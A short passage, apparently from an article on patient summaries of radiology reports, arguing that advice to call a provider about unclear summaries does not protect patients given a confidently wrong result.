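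Without such a requirement, patients have to do much of the checking themselves. The College advises them to talk to their provider or radiologist if anything in a summary is "unclear, confusing or worrisome". This is sensible when a summary is badly written, but a patient who is wrongly told that the blood supply to the brain is normal has no reason to call.
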